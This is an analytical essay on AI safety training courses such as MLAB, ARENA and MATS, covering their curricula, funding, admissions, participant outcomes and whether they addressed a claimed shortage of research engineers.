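*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) describes what the first group did. Participants prepared by learning array programming, or doing arithmetic on whole grids of numbers at once. In the first week they used it to write a renderer, a program that turns a description of a scene into a picture. They then built ResNet, a network that recognises images, layer by layer, and loaded the weights (the numbers a network learns) from a trained copy. They also wrote the algorithms that adjust weights during training, and a small clone of PyTorch. The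 clone centred on backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. On an optional day, they could write low-level code for graphics chips and compare its speed with PyTorch's.

The second week was about language models. Participants built BERT, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word. They trained BERT a little further to sort texts into categories, and GPT-2 to imitate a particular body of writing. They also tried some interpretability methods on GPT-2 and learned data-parallel training, in which each of several chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples.

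In the third week, participants learned two ways to train a model that is too big for one chip. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, while tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer across chips. They then studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and applied it to language models. One optional day covered a theoretical problem in alignment, how to get a model to report what it knows. An optional fourth week was for projects and for asking alignment researchers questions.

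Participants spent about eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people work through a problem together, or about 120 hours of writing code over three five-day weeks. They also had lectures and readings. Redwood did not expect everyone to finish, and preferred people to understand the material deeply.

### Why so little of it was about alignment

The lack of alignment material in the main curriculum surprised participants. Shlegeris explained that alignment research on machine-learning systems "basically just requires the same skills" as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. He made an exception for interpretability, because looking inside a model is a good way to learn how it works and he expected the skill to be useful in many kinds of research.

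Shlegeris set so many small coding exercises because someone who writes one piece of a network finds out within minutes whether it works, whereas someone who reads papers or tries to reproduce a whole one may wait much longer. He had been a student at App Academy and had enjoyed it, despite being more experienced than his classmates.

These are arguments about how people learn, and they would hold even if the field had too many engineers. Neither of Redwood Research's two announcements mentions a shortage. Redwood even recommended MLAB to people who intended to do theoretical research, which suggests that the course's purpose was not to fill engineering posts. It did hire some attendees, so MLAB also helped it recruit.

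The argument has a gap, though, because understanding a network helps a researcher run an experiment but not judge which experiments are worth running. Employers later described that judgement as perhaps the most important skill, and the hardest to develop. Shlegeris could reply that three weeks is too short to teach it.

His argument also implies that the skills MLAB taught were just as useful for capabilities work. Redwood could do little about that through the syllabus, so it relied on admissions and strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or in other parts of effective altruism. ARENA has the same problem and also addresses it through admissions. Its report on the January and February 2026 run lists two criteria for choosing participants, first how likely they are to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, and second their technical aptitude, especially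 in programming.

### From MLAB to ARENA

ARENA inherited exercises and people from MLAB. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, explains how he writes exercises. He says MLAB's exercises were the basis for most of ARENA's first chapter. He learned about one of the papers he later taught from a talk at the second MLAB, and then explained it to participants at a spin-off in Boston in early 2023.

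ARENA's report on its second run, which lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, names another source for the programme, a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton (not the Hilton who wrote the 80,000 Hours review). It consisted of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models. Jacob Hilton expected most newcomers to find it hard, especially without a mentor. ARENA added teaching assistants, programming partners and a fixed timetable.

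The report calls hands-on engineering experience a "massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". This describes what holds back an applicant, whereas Jones's similar claim was about what held back research. Someone without engineering experience may be unable to get a job even if employers have more engineers than they can use, since that is when employers can most easily insist on experience. ARENA's evidence was also about learners. Participants had not studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in their undergraduate courses, and people found it hard to learn alone. The same report describes jobs at the top safety labs as rare and highly competitive.

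ARENA's 2023 course had a chapter on training at scale, the subject closest to the work that Anthropic was short of people to do. Participants rated it lower than the early chapters and felt that ready-made libraries had hidden the details they needed to understand. ARENA then decided to drop it as a separate chapter and move the most important parts elsewhere. None of the weekly topics in the 2024 or October 2026 syllabus is about training across many machines. The decision made sense for a short course, since practising such work properly takes a large cluster and a large codebase. But it moved ARENA further from training the engineers Jones wanted, which is hard to explain if supplying them was its aim.

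McDougall's method of writing exercises also favours certain subjects. He starts from working code, such as a public notebook, and reproduces the main results while writing explanations to himself. Then he removes parts of the code for students to fill in. Anthropic had published a notebook with its paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, and his first exercises on that paper were the notebook with a few lines missing. He looks for active research areas that teach both theory and coding and don't need much computing power. He left out one influential technique partly because work on it had slowed and partly because he thought students would find it unsatisfying to implement.

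Interpretability of small models meets these criteria very well. It took up a very large share of the 2023 course. ARENA admitted that the balance was wrong, and suspected that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA offered so much material on it. If so, the number of newcomers who want to do a kind of research is poor evidence of how much the field needs it.

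### One exercise, step by step

In one of ARENA's central exercises, participants build GPT-2 and check it against the original. *Transformers from scratch*, an independent guide to ARENA's material by arena-in-12-weeks, follows the text "The cat sat on the mat" through the model. The text has six tokens, and the software adds a marker at the start, for a total of seven. The model represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, so it handles the text as a 1 × 7 × 768 grid, where the 1 is the number of texts.

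The hardest part to write is attention, which lets the model use information from earlier in the text. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 attention heads in each layer. For every token, each head calculates three lists of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it to determine how much of each token's value to use.

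The participant first multiplies the grid by three sets of weights to get the queries, keys and values. Each of the three has the shape 1 × 7 × 12 × 64. The participant then scores every pair of tokens. If *q* is the query of one token and *k* is the key of another, the score is

*q* · *k* / √64

or, in words, the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by eight. Dividing keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Each head now has a seven-by-seven table of scores.

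GPT-2 has to predict the next word, so it must not use later ones. The participant replaces every score that refers to a later token with minus infinity, then applies a function called softmax, which turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, with zero for the later tokens. In the guide's example, one head's weights for "sat" are 0.638 on the starting marker, 0.175 on "sat" itself and zero on "on", "the" and "mat". The participant then uses these weights to average the values, and converts the result back to the shape 1 × 7 × 768 so that the model can add it to the original grid.

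Participants check shapes first, because a wrong shape shows that a step has gone wrong. But the check misses many errors, since someone who forgets to block the later tokens or swaps the queries and keys still gets a seven-by-seven table. So participants also test each part and load GPT-2's published weights into the finished model. If the code is right, the model gives the same predictions as the original, such as "on" after "The cat sat".

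Implementing attention is good practice for interpretability. A researcher who has done it knows where to record or change a head's weights, and can tell when a surprising result is probably a bug. The exercise also teaches people to turn a formula into efficient code.

The exercise leaves out much of what makes a great engineer valuable to a lab. It takes a few dozen lines of code, and someone else has already divided up the problem and written the tests. Participants don't have to read a colleague's code or keep an old system working. When Anthropic's team needed to shuffle 100 terabytes of activations, it had no reference answer to compare with. Participants don't practise research judgement either, because they know from the start what the right result is.

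### Who got in, and where the courses spread

The bootcamps mostly took people who could already program. For its second MLAB, Redwood wanted "already strong programmers" with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. It gave applicants online tests, then spoke to them. ARENA, which describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", also uses an application form, a coding test and an interview. Its test resembles the short puzzles on the website LeetCode, which many technology companies use in hiring.

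So the two courses could increase the number of programmers who knew machine learning, but not the number of good programmers. This fits Anthropic's remark that machine learning was the easy part to teach.

The earliest courses modelled on MLAB had lower entry requirements. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* describes a two-week bootcamp, held in spring 2023, with a curriculum based on MLAB. Applicants needed only familiarity with Python and basic linear algebra, though those accepted had to spend 12 to 24 hours on preparation. The previous round had attracted 125 applicants for 20 places. The organisers especially wanted teaching assistants who had completed MLAB or one of its offshoots, and one of their earlier assistants, Rudolf Laine, said the job had helped him revise what he learned at MLAB.

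Other courses started around the same time. ML4Good advertised a bootcamp in France in June 2022, in a post that linked to Redwood's announcement, and has since received grants to train early-career professionals in machine learning and alignment. Oxford later had a bootcamp called ARBOx. ML Safety Scholars, which did not grow out of MLAB, ran in the summer of 2022 and overlapped with the second MLAB by only a week, so Redwood told applicants they could do both.

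MLAB could have spread faster if its material had been public. When Redwood announced the second run, one reader wanted to organise an unofficial version in Finland. ARENA published its exercises online and set up a discussion group for people studying alone. By 2026 it had moved everything to a new website, partly for use by other programmes. Small groups can use the 12-week guide, for example, to work through ARENA's notebooks together once a week. An organiser starting a course can now get a full set of tested coding exercises for free, but there is no obvious equivalent for teaching someone to choose a research question.

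### What ARENA's funder paid for

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to ARENA in February 2023. Its largest grant to ARENA, recorded in Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025), was 55 times the size of the first.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $18,800 | Help people interested in AI safety to improve their technical skills in machine learning | Open Philanthropy |
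| May 2023 | $146,165, to AI Safety Support | Help them to improve their technical expertise in machine learning | Good Ventures |
| May 2023 | $223,569, to Conjecture, which was to host the course | As above | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | £100,000 ($127,350) | Help them to develop technical expertise in machine learning | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2024 | £245,895 ($318,272) | Provide what talented people need for "upskilling in ML engineering", so that they can contribute to alignment in technical roles | Good Ventures |
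| January 2025 | £845,790 ($1,037,061) | As above | Good Ventures |

These grants add up to about $1.87 million. Their descriptions changed from machine-learning skills in 2023 to machine-learning engineering in 2024. The new wording almost exactly repeats the mission statement that ARENA had published in its call for applicants to the 2024 course, so it shows how ARENA described itself and is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had become convinced of a shortage of engineers. None of the six descriptions mentions such a shortage.

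From 2024, Open Philanthropy classed its grants to ARENA as "capacity building" for work on global catastrophic risks. It had made earlier grants to ARENA under its programme on risks from advanced AI. The new category covers efforts to bring more capable people into a field, and a funder can support that aim without prioritising engineers over researchers.

Open Philanthropy did not put most of its training money into engineers. Its *AI Safety Support* lists a recommended $1,240,840 for the fourth MATS cohort alone, more than twice what ARENA received in the whole of 2023. Each MATS place probably cost more, because fellows had research mentors and a much longer programme, so the totals don't show which kind of training Open Philanthropy thought more valuable. But it was willing to pay heavily for research training while giving ARENA much less.

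Open Philanthropy also supported other bootcamps. It recommended two grants totalling $284,629 for courses in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for student research at Harvard and MIT. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) reports a grant of £114,504, and a later grant to ML4Good was for £709,496 over two years. By then, coding bootcamps had become a regular part of its spending on the field.

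### Did the claim cause the courses?

Jones's post cannot have caused MLAB, because he published it on 23 November 2021. Redwood and Lightcone had announced the course on 3 November, closed applications on 15 November and hoped to give everyone a decision by 22 November. One person who replied to the announcement had filled in an earlier form to register interest, so the plan was older than the announcement. Some of Jones's readers had heard of MLAB, and one of them set up an online group for people who wanted to study its curriculum without attending.

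Jones and the founders of MLAB were more likely responding to the same events. Language models had become worth experimenting on, and few people in AI safety knew how to work with them. The hope of turning programmers into safety researchers also predated both Jones's post and MLAB. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a $150,000 grant made when the funder was still called the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute planned to give stipends and guidance to promising programmers considering a move into AI safety. In 2018, three years before Jones's post, 80,000 Hours published a guide to machine-learning engineering for people interested in safety.

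Jones's post could still have helped later courses. ARENA started more than a year later, put "research engineer" in its name and described a bottleneck. But ARENA credits MLAB and Jacob Hilton for its curriculum, and its founder came to it through MLAB. A course very like ARENA would probably have existed without the post, perhaps with fewer applicants or a less enthusiastic funder. Nobody seems to have asked early applicants or grantmakers what persuaded them, so the size of that effect is unknown.

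Jones's post reached beginners partly through AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course built on readings and discussion. The course's 2022 careers reading list included the post among 11 optional readings, of which participants were to choose two or three. The post came second, after a guide called *How to start coding*, and the course told people with less programming experience to choose from the earlier items. It was therefore directing novices to a post that Jones had written for people who could already improve PyTorch. The course's suggested next steps included a programming course and coding bootcamps.

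The main reading, Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, gave a more balanced view than Jones did. Gleave wrote that a lack of both experienced researchers and research engineers was holding back progress. Most of the industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred to add researchers, although they would rather hire a great engineer than an average researcher. Participants who read both Gleave and Jones would have learned that the experts disagreed, or at least that labs differed.

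Gleave also helps explain why so many courses taught coding. He divides technical research into four parts: software engineering, turning an idea into a working model, choosing and designing the research, and theory. A strong software engineer can usually learn to build models, though they need time to get used to the work. Learning to direct research or do theory takes much longer and requires working with experienced researchers. Someone with a month, a room and a few teaching assistants can therefore run a useful course in building models, whether or not that is what the field needs most.

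Code is also easy to mark. A test can show 30 participants whether their attention layers work, but judging a research proposal takes an expert, who may still be unsure. In 2023, ARENA wanted a better way to assess participants' independent research but had to rely largely on impressions of their final projects. GPT-2 was small and its weights were free, so every participant could compare their work with a real language model.

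These explanations fit the content of the courses better than a shortage of engineers does. A course designed around Jones's post would have spent its time on large codebases, clusters and code changes that colleagues have to review. MLAB covered some of this in its work on parallel training, but most of its exercises were small, self-contained and cheap to run, and ARENA's became more so. The claim that engineers were scarce better explains why people wanted to attend and what they hoped to do afterwards.

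Other kinds of training also continued, though they might not have if everyone had accepted that engineers were the bottleneck. In the winter of 2022, the MATS mentors included Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and Nate Soares, who worked mainly on theory, as well as Neel Nanda and others who ran experiments. Scholars trained online for six weeks and did independent research in Berkeley for two months. MATS ran a separate stream for each research agenda, with its own selection questions, so applicants to theoretical and empirical streams did not need the same skills. Introductory reading courses continued as well, and the early Cambridge bootcamps preferred applicants who had already taken one.

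### What changed by 2026

In September 2024, ARENA made its first large addition, a week on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. It added the week because evaluations had become a crucial part of AI safety and it knew of no good teaching material on them. Participants began with threat modelling, working out how a system might cause harm and what evidence would reveal the danger. They then used language models to write test questions, ran the tests in Inspect and built AI agents to test.

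This took less low-level programming than building GPT-2 and more judgement about what to measure. Participants particularly enjoyed threat modelling and the tests of agents. After the first run, ARENA decided to spend less time on writing prompts by hand and more on the software for running tests. It also wanted harder material, because participants thought learning the week's content alone would have taken them 1.6 weeks, compared with 3.7 weeks for the interpretability content.

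ARENA made a larger expansion after the early 2026 course. McDougall wrote a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two. One covers emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found when they trained a model on insecure code. The others cover why models misbehave, how to interpret models that reason step by step, the "psychology" of language models, and AI agents that investigate other models. ARENA also added newer interpretability methods and material on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. ARENA explained that safety techniques can become obsolete within months, and it hoped to hire someone to update the course full time.

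Shlegeris had told people to study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. ARENA now teaches some of both in the same month. All five sets of exercises would take one to two weeks, which is longer than the course allows, so participants finish the core exercises and then choose among the rest. Research projects have also become more central. In MLAB they were part of an optional fourth week, while ARENA gives everyone a final week to reproduce a paper or try something new.

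The core curriculum is still recognisable from 2022. In its call for applications to the October and November 2026 course, ARENA promised "ML engineering skills, community, and confidence". At the start, participants would spend most days pair programming. The first compulsory week included building GPT-2, and the next covered reinforcement learning, as MLAB's third week had. ARENA had planned nearly the same structure for May and June.

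The call contains no rule on AI coding assistants for the exercises or the entry test. The closest thing to one is a line saying that the optional first week would cover "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning". This was probably left over from an older version, since those models were years out of date by then and ARENA had used the same line to advertise the January 2026 course. Teaching assistants may well give participants more specific advice in person.

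The case for building GPT-2 by hand depends on what the exercise is for. Shlegeris set it in 2022 to teach people how a language model works, not because anyone needed another copy of GPT-2. An AI assistant that explains an error could help with that, but one that writes the whole attention layer would remove the practice. If the aim is instead to supply labs with people who can write this kind of code quickly, the exercise is less useful when an AI system can write the code for them.

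## What happened to the people who were trained

If engineers were the scarcest people in AI safety and the coding courses produced more of them, employers should have hired the graduates quickly, and the training should have been the reason. The records of MLAB and ARENA provide evidence on both points, but ARENA collected most of its figures on the last day of each course, before most graduates had time to change careers.

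### MLAB's first hires

MLAB comes closest to fitting the prediction. By the spring after its January 2022 course, Redwood Research had hired three of the 28 participants and offered a job to a fourth, who chose work outside alignment. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't take a job straight away, so only about nine were free to accept an offer.

However, Redwood had chosen the participants from a large pool and then watched them program for three weeks, so it would have learned a lot about them even if the course had taught them nothing. It also hired three of the teaching assistants, who were there to teach the material. MLAB clearly worked as a long job interview for the organisation that designed it. It is harder to tell whether the lessons made anyone more employable.

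### ARENA, cohort by cohort

ARENA's first run had only five full-time participants. About a year later, its founder, Callum McDougall, listed what they had gone on to do, including internships, papers with the safety researcher Owain Evans, places at MATS, a grant for independent research and a job in interpretability at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Most of these were steps towards becoming a researcher rather than engineering posts.

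After the second run, in 2023, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA whether any participants might suit them. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall took this as a sign that the labs wanted the skills ARENA taught. These enquiries are the best evidence of such demand in ARENA's reports. OpenAI hired one participant for a team that evaluates models, and another reached the final round for a research-engineering job at DeepMind. Many of the others were undergraduates who would not be looking for work for a year or two.

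The table compares the second cohort with the five cohorts from autumn 2024 onwards. It leaves out the third, which had 11 participants. Skill gains are the average increases in participants' self-ratings, out of ten, in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, in that order.

| Cohort | Applicants | Participants | Professional software experience | Skill gains | Full-time safety posts at the end |
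|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, mid-2023 | Not given | At least 16 | Not given | No before-and-after ratings | 1 hired soon afterwards |
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 10 with over four years | Rated only at the end | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 5 with over one year | 2.7, 3.2, 3.6 | 8, most offered before the course |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 6 with over one year | 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 4 |
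| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 7 with over one year | 3.3, 3.0, 3.4 | None reported |
| ARENA 8.0, mid-2026 | 571 | 26 | 4 with over one year | 2.7, 3.0, 3.6 | 6, all offered before the course |

Applications doubled between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, while the number of places hardly changed. For the mid-2026 course, ARENA accepted about 6% of applicants.

### Fewer engineers, more academics

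In autumn 2024, ten of the 33 participants had worked for more than four years as software engineers at what ARENA called top companies. This was close to the intake that Jones's claim would suggest. By mid-2026, only four of 26 participants had at least a year of professional experience, and twelve held doctorates or were working towards them. On arrival, one was employed as a software engineer, eight were doctoral students, and another eight were already doing AI safety work or fellowships.

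The change was uneven, and the early 2026 cohort included many mid-career engineers who wanted to leave ordinary software jobs. Still, the number of participants with a doctorate, finished or in progress, rose from four in 2024 to 11 in spring 2025 and never fell below seven after that. ARENA had not planned the initial jump, but suggested that its selection process might have caused it by favouring people who could show they had already engaged seriously with AI safety.

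So ARENA was no longer mainly converting software engineers, if it ever had been. The engineering lessons could still be useful. The mid-2026 participants came from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, and on arrival they rated their PyTorch skills at 4.3 out of ten, lower than the previous three cohorts had. Labs expect their researchers to code well, and a physicist who already knows how to design an experiment may gain more from a month of coding than a programmer with ten years' experience would.

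### Jobs that came before the course

Across the five cohorts from autumn 2024 to mid-2026, 22 of the 143 participants had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety when they finished. All six in the mid-2026 cohort had received their offers before the course began, as had most of the eight in the spring 2025 cohort, who were mainly going to be research scientists or doctoral students. That leaves at most 11 people, under 8% of participants, who could have found a position during the course.

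This is a harsh test, because hiring can take months, and even a lab that badly needed engineers would struggle to make an offer within five weeks. In mid-2026 another six participants were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of being at ARENA or in the London office that hosts it. ARENA counted those two as placements that would not have happened otherwise, although neither had been hired yet. Eight more were applying for jobs and five planned to.

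According to ARENA, people who already had positions in spring 2025 came largely because the material would help them do the work better. They thought it was worth five weeks of their time, which suggests that the skills are useful in research. But their employers had chosen them before the training, so a lack of it can't have kept them out of the field.

One reader of the autumn 2024 report asked how four people had got through hiring so quickly and what would have happened without ARENA, and another asked about the cost. Open Philanthropy's grant that summer works out at about £7,450 per participant, if it paid for that cohort and nothing else. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective technical programmes, since it covered travel and accommodation but paid no stipends. It also saw some value in helping people discover that the work didn't suit them, as two of the 33 had begun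 to suspect. The reader thought five weeks with all expenses paid was an expensive way to find that out.

### How much did participants learn?

Participants usually rated themselves about three points higher at the end than at the start. These ratings depend on mood and modesty as well as skill. The mid-2026 cohort rated itself lower on arrival than the previous one, although ARENA had chosen it from the largest pool of applicants so far. ARENA's explanation was that researchers from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn.

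People can also discover during a course that they knew less than they thought, which means that their first rating was too high and their apparent gain is too small. ARENA noticed this in autumn 2025 and asked the next two cohorts how accurate their first ratings had been. In early 2026, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In mid-2026, most thought their ratings had been about right, a sizeable minority thought too low, and two people thought too high. The errors therefore understate some people's gains and overstate others', but they make small differences between cohorts meaningless.

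Gains on specific tasks were larger. In mid-2026, participants' confidence that they could build one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, but they had just built one with a partner beside them and teaching assistants on call. An employer would want to know whether they could do something similar alone, three months later, in somebody else's codebase, but ARENA relied on surveys, which can't measure that.

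Participants in the five later cohorts estimated that they would have needed nine to eleven weeks to learn the whole course alone. If they were right, ARENA saved them about a month. One participant doubted that speed was the point and said the course mainly "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

ARENA has no control group of similar people who did not attend. This hardly matters for measuring skills, because few people learn reinforcement learning in five weeks without deliberately studying it. But it makes the effect on careers much harder to judge, since ARENA picks strong programmers who are already committed to AI safety, and many of them would probably have entered the field anyway. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact the 2023 participants after about six months to ask whether the course had helped them get jobs and whether they used what they had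 learned. Such a follow-up is more useful than a survey on the last day, but it still cannot show what would have happened to the participants without ARENA.

### How MATS alumni fared

MATS offers a comparison because its fellows do research with a mentor instead of set exercises. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS listed the combined figure, 78%, first in its findings.

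Only 46% of the alumni answered the survey. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others did, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the share among respondents may be too high.

Independent researchers are also weak evidence of what employers need, because many live on grants and some would rather have a job. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Asked how MATS had helped, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned a record that employers could easily recognise.

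One alumnus thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another wished they had waited a year to attend MATS, a research fellowship, because they had since picked up more machine-learning skills at ARENA, a coding course.

A smaller MATS group did less well. These scholars had continued their research in an extension in spring 2024, so they had months of mentored research behind them, more than a bootcamp provides. Most wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but by December 17% had not found a job and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. The percentages fit a group of about 18, so the 6% was probably one person. Five months is a short time, and some may have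 joined a lab later.

MATS's more recent figures are better. In its call for applications to its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at labs, government bodies and non-profits. MATS was recruiting applicants and did not explain there how it counted. Still, a total of more than 200 makes it unlikely that employers had no use for newcomers. They took on many people who had trained in research, and MATS, unlike ARENA, gives each fellow a mentor who can vouch for them.

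### Did better coders do better research?

In three MATS cohorts, applicants took the same timed coding test, and mentors later rated the fellows. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an unsigned working analysis, found that an applicant who met the bar for admission had a 70–78% chance of having scored higher than one who did not. Among fellows, however, the scores had almost no relation to the mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that fellows with higher scores always got higher ratings.

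This is weaker evidence against the view that coding is what limits research than it first appears, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted. Someone admitted with a mediocre coding score probably has other strengths, such as a good publication record, which would hide any benefit of coding skill among the fellows. Mentors scored fellows on subject knowledge, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not on the quality of their code. A timed test may also be a bad measure of engineering, as one of MATS's readers objected in 2024.

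*MATS fellow selection* (2026) recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, a practical conclusion that is better supported than the theoretical one. ARENA also uses a coding test, and if that test has the same weakness, some of the people ARENA rejects would do as well in research as those it accepts.

### Exercises or research sprints

A research manager at MATS went further in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, where he argued that ARENA's exercises did not teach the skills the field was short of. The exercises have right answers, whereas a researcher has to choose the experiment, set up the computers, write code with the help of language models and decide what to do when the result is unclear. He had been both a participant and a teaching assistant on the course, and he called it "obviously valuable", but he thought it worked mainly as a way to show other programmes that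 someone was good.

He proposed replacing the exercises with four one-week research projects. The first three would cover interpretability, evaluations, and training models to have a particular flaw so that researchers can study it. In the fourth week, participants would choose a subject or contribute to open-source software alongside its maintainers. An optional week beforehand would teach practical skills such as estimating how many GPUs an experiment needs, running code safely in isolation and managing a project. Applicants would need to know ARENA's existing material. MATS fellows could mentor participants for a week at a time, which would also give the fellows practice.

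The open-source week is the part of the plan closest to Jones's pull-request test. The manager also pointed out that ARENA leaves out much of everyday machine-learning engineering, including cleaning data, managing a cluster and finding good settings for a training run.

He gave two reasons for thinking that ARENA was mostly a signal. Many participants had already done safety research before they arrived. At least four graduates of ARBOx, the two-week Oxford course based on ARENA's material, had gone on to elite fellowships, so the extra three weeks at ARENA might not add much. He later clarified that "signalling" might be the wrong word. He meant that ARENA, ARBOx and the fellowships all select for similar qualities, so their graduates would do well whatever the courses taught.

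James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, accepted that a place there sends a signal, as a place at MATS does, but found the evidence weak because ARBOx's record could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. He also said that ARENA had studied borderline applicants in unpublished work and found that attending made a difference to what they did next.

Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed out is potentially the best evidence on either side. The two groups should be much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the course and not from selection. ARENA has not published the numbers, so nobody else can judge how large the difference is or how many people it is based on. Hindmarch admitted that the result could not settle the dispute, because those who got in gained both the training and ARENA's name on their CV. ARENA could separate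 the two effects by giving both groups the same research task some months later and having someone mark it without knowing who had attended.

An organiser of ARBOx reported a survey in which participants gave an average of 9.15 out of ten to the statement that the course had helped them develop technical skills, far more than they gave to statements about signalling. Those who had already done safety research found the course no less useful. The organiser thought a large part of the benefit was confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, and acknowledged that surveys taken on the last day can mislead. Participants may also underrate signalling because they may not know when having the course on their CV gets them an interview.

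Participants who already had jobs lined up are a problem for the signalling theory. They had little need to impress an employer, yet they gave up five weeks to attend. One commenter made a similar point about people who take ARENA after MATS, since ARENA adds no signal beyond MATS. The manager replied that taking ARENA after MATS might even look bad, and that these people would have been better off doing research projects.

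A graduate of both programmes largely agreed with him. The graduate thought most of the valuable material would fit into a week, and that solving ARENA's exercises had not noticeably improved their research skills. For this graduate, the greatest benefits were confidence, the validation of being accepted, friendships and contact with people in the field. Alumni in the MATS survey also valued the people they met, and 82% called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

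In 2024, ARENA participants named meeting people most often as the most valuable thing they had gained. In mid-2026, they named machine-learning skills and knowledge 18 times and personal connections 12. MATS's data are just as mixed. *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, concludes that connections and credentials mattered most, but more respondents chose increased skill (32) than a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) or a mentor's reference (21). The conclusion holds only if one adds the last three together. Most respondents were also alumni who had done well.

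The two sides disagreed only a little about the proposal. Hindmarch expected four weeks of research projects to be more effective than the exercises for people who had already mastered the material. But he doubted that enough people would master it beforehand, since most struggle to work through it alone. There were also already plenty of research programmes and few that taught the basics. He and the ARBOx organiser would both have liked the projects to be a separate course. The manager replied that ARENA's participants were no longer beginners and that most could manage a research project on arrival. The mid-2026 intake gives him some support, since eight of the 26 participants had come from safety work or fellowships, but the low marks participants gave themselves at the start suggest that many still had basics to learn.

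### Did graduates go into capabilities work?

One reader's first reaction to the 2023 results was that ARENA had "successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". Another added that safety work paid less and was less secure, so graduates might end up in capabilities jobs they would rather not have taken. It would be hard to tell from what graduates did in their first year where they would be in their third.

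McDougall replied that ARENA had advertised mainly where people already knew about alignment, and had selected strongly for that knowledge. Every participant had chosen a final project related to alignment, although ARENA did not strictly require it. The median participant put their chance of a career in technical safety at over 70%. McDougall said he would change his mind if check-ins a year or more later found a significant share of graduates working on capabilities, but he thought this very unlikely. He and O’Rourke also held back from adding some new subjects to ARENA's teaching material, partly because good public exercises might also help people doing capabilities research.

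Selecting for commitment can favour people who already work in AI safety, since they are often the applicants who can best prove their interest, but they need the least help to enter the field. Training an experienced engineer from an ordinary software company is more likely to add someone to the field, but that engineer's commitment is harder to judge.

The best figure on where people ended up comes from MATS. In its 2024 survey, only one respondent (1.4%) worked or interned in capabilities. MATS then published a correction listing three alumni in that category, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also did alignment. The third was at an incubator for AI safety start-ups. The line between capabilities and safety work is clearly blurred,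 and alumni with capabilities jobs may have been less willing to reply.

A graduate of ARENA's 2023 course wrote that there was a good chance they would work on capabilities the following year. They would mostly have preferred alignment and were applying to several labs, but had gone several months with little or no funding. If that continued, they would need a job, and they thought capabilities work would be better than trading or a post outside machine learning. They were trained, motivated and willing to move at a time when the field was supposedly desperate for engineers. They may not have met the labs' standard, but they needed a salary, which another course would not have provided.

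## How much engineering coding agents now do

When Jones appealed for engineers in 2021, people wrote nearly all research code. By 2026 they could hand much of it to coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human direction. If agents can do the engineers' work, the shortage should ease. Whether they can do it depends on the part of the job, and each of the best measurements covers a different part.

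### What agents finish inside the labs

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how its research staff use agents. In March, agents finished an estimated 23% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they finished 46% without anyone stepping in. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

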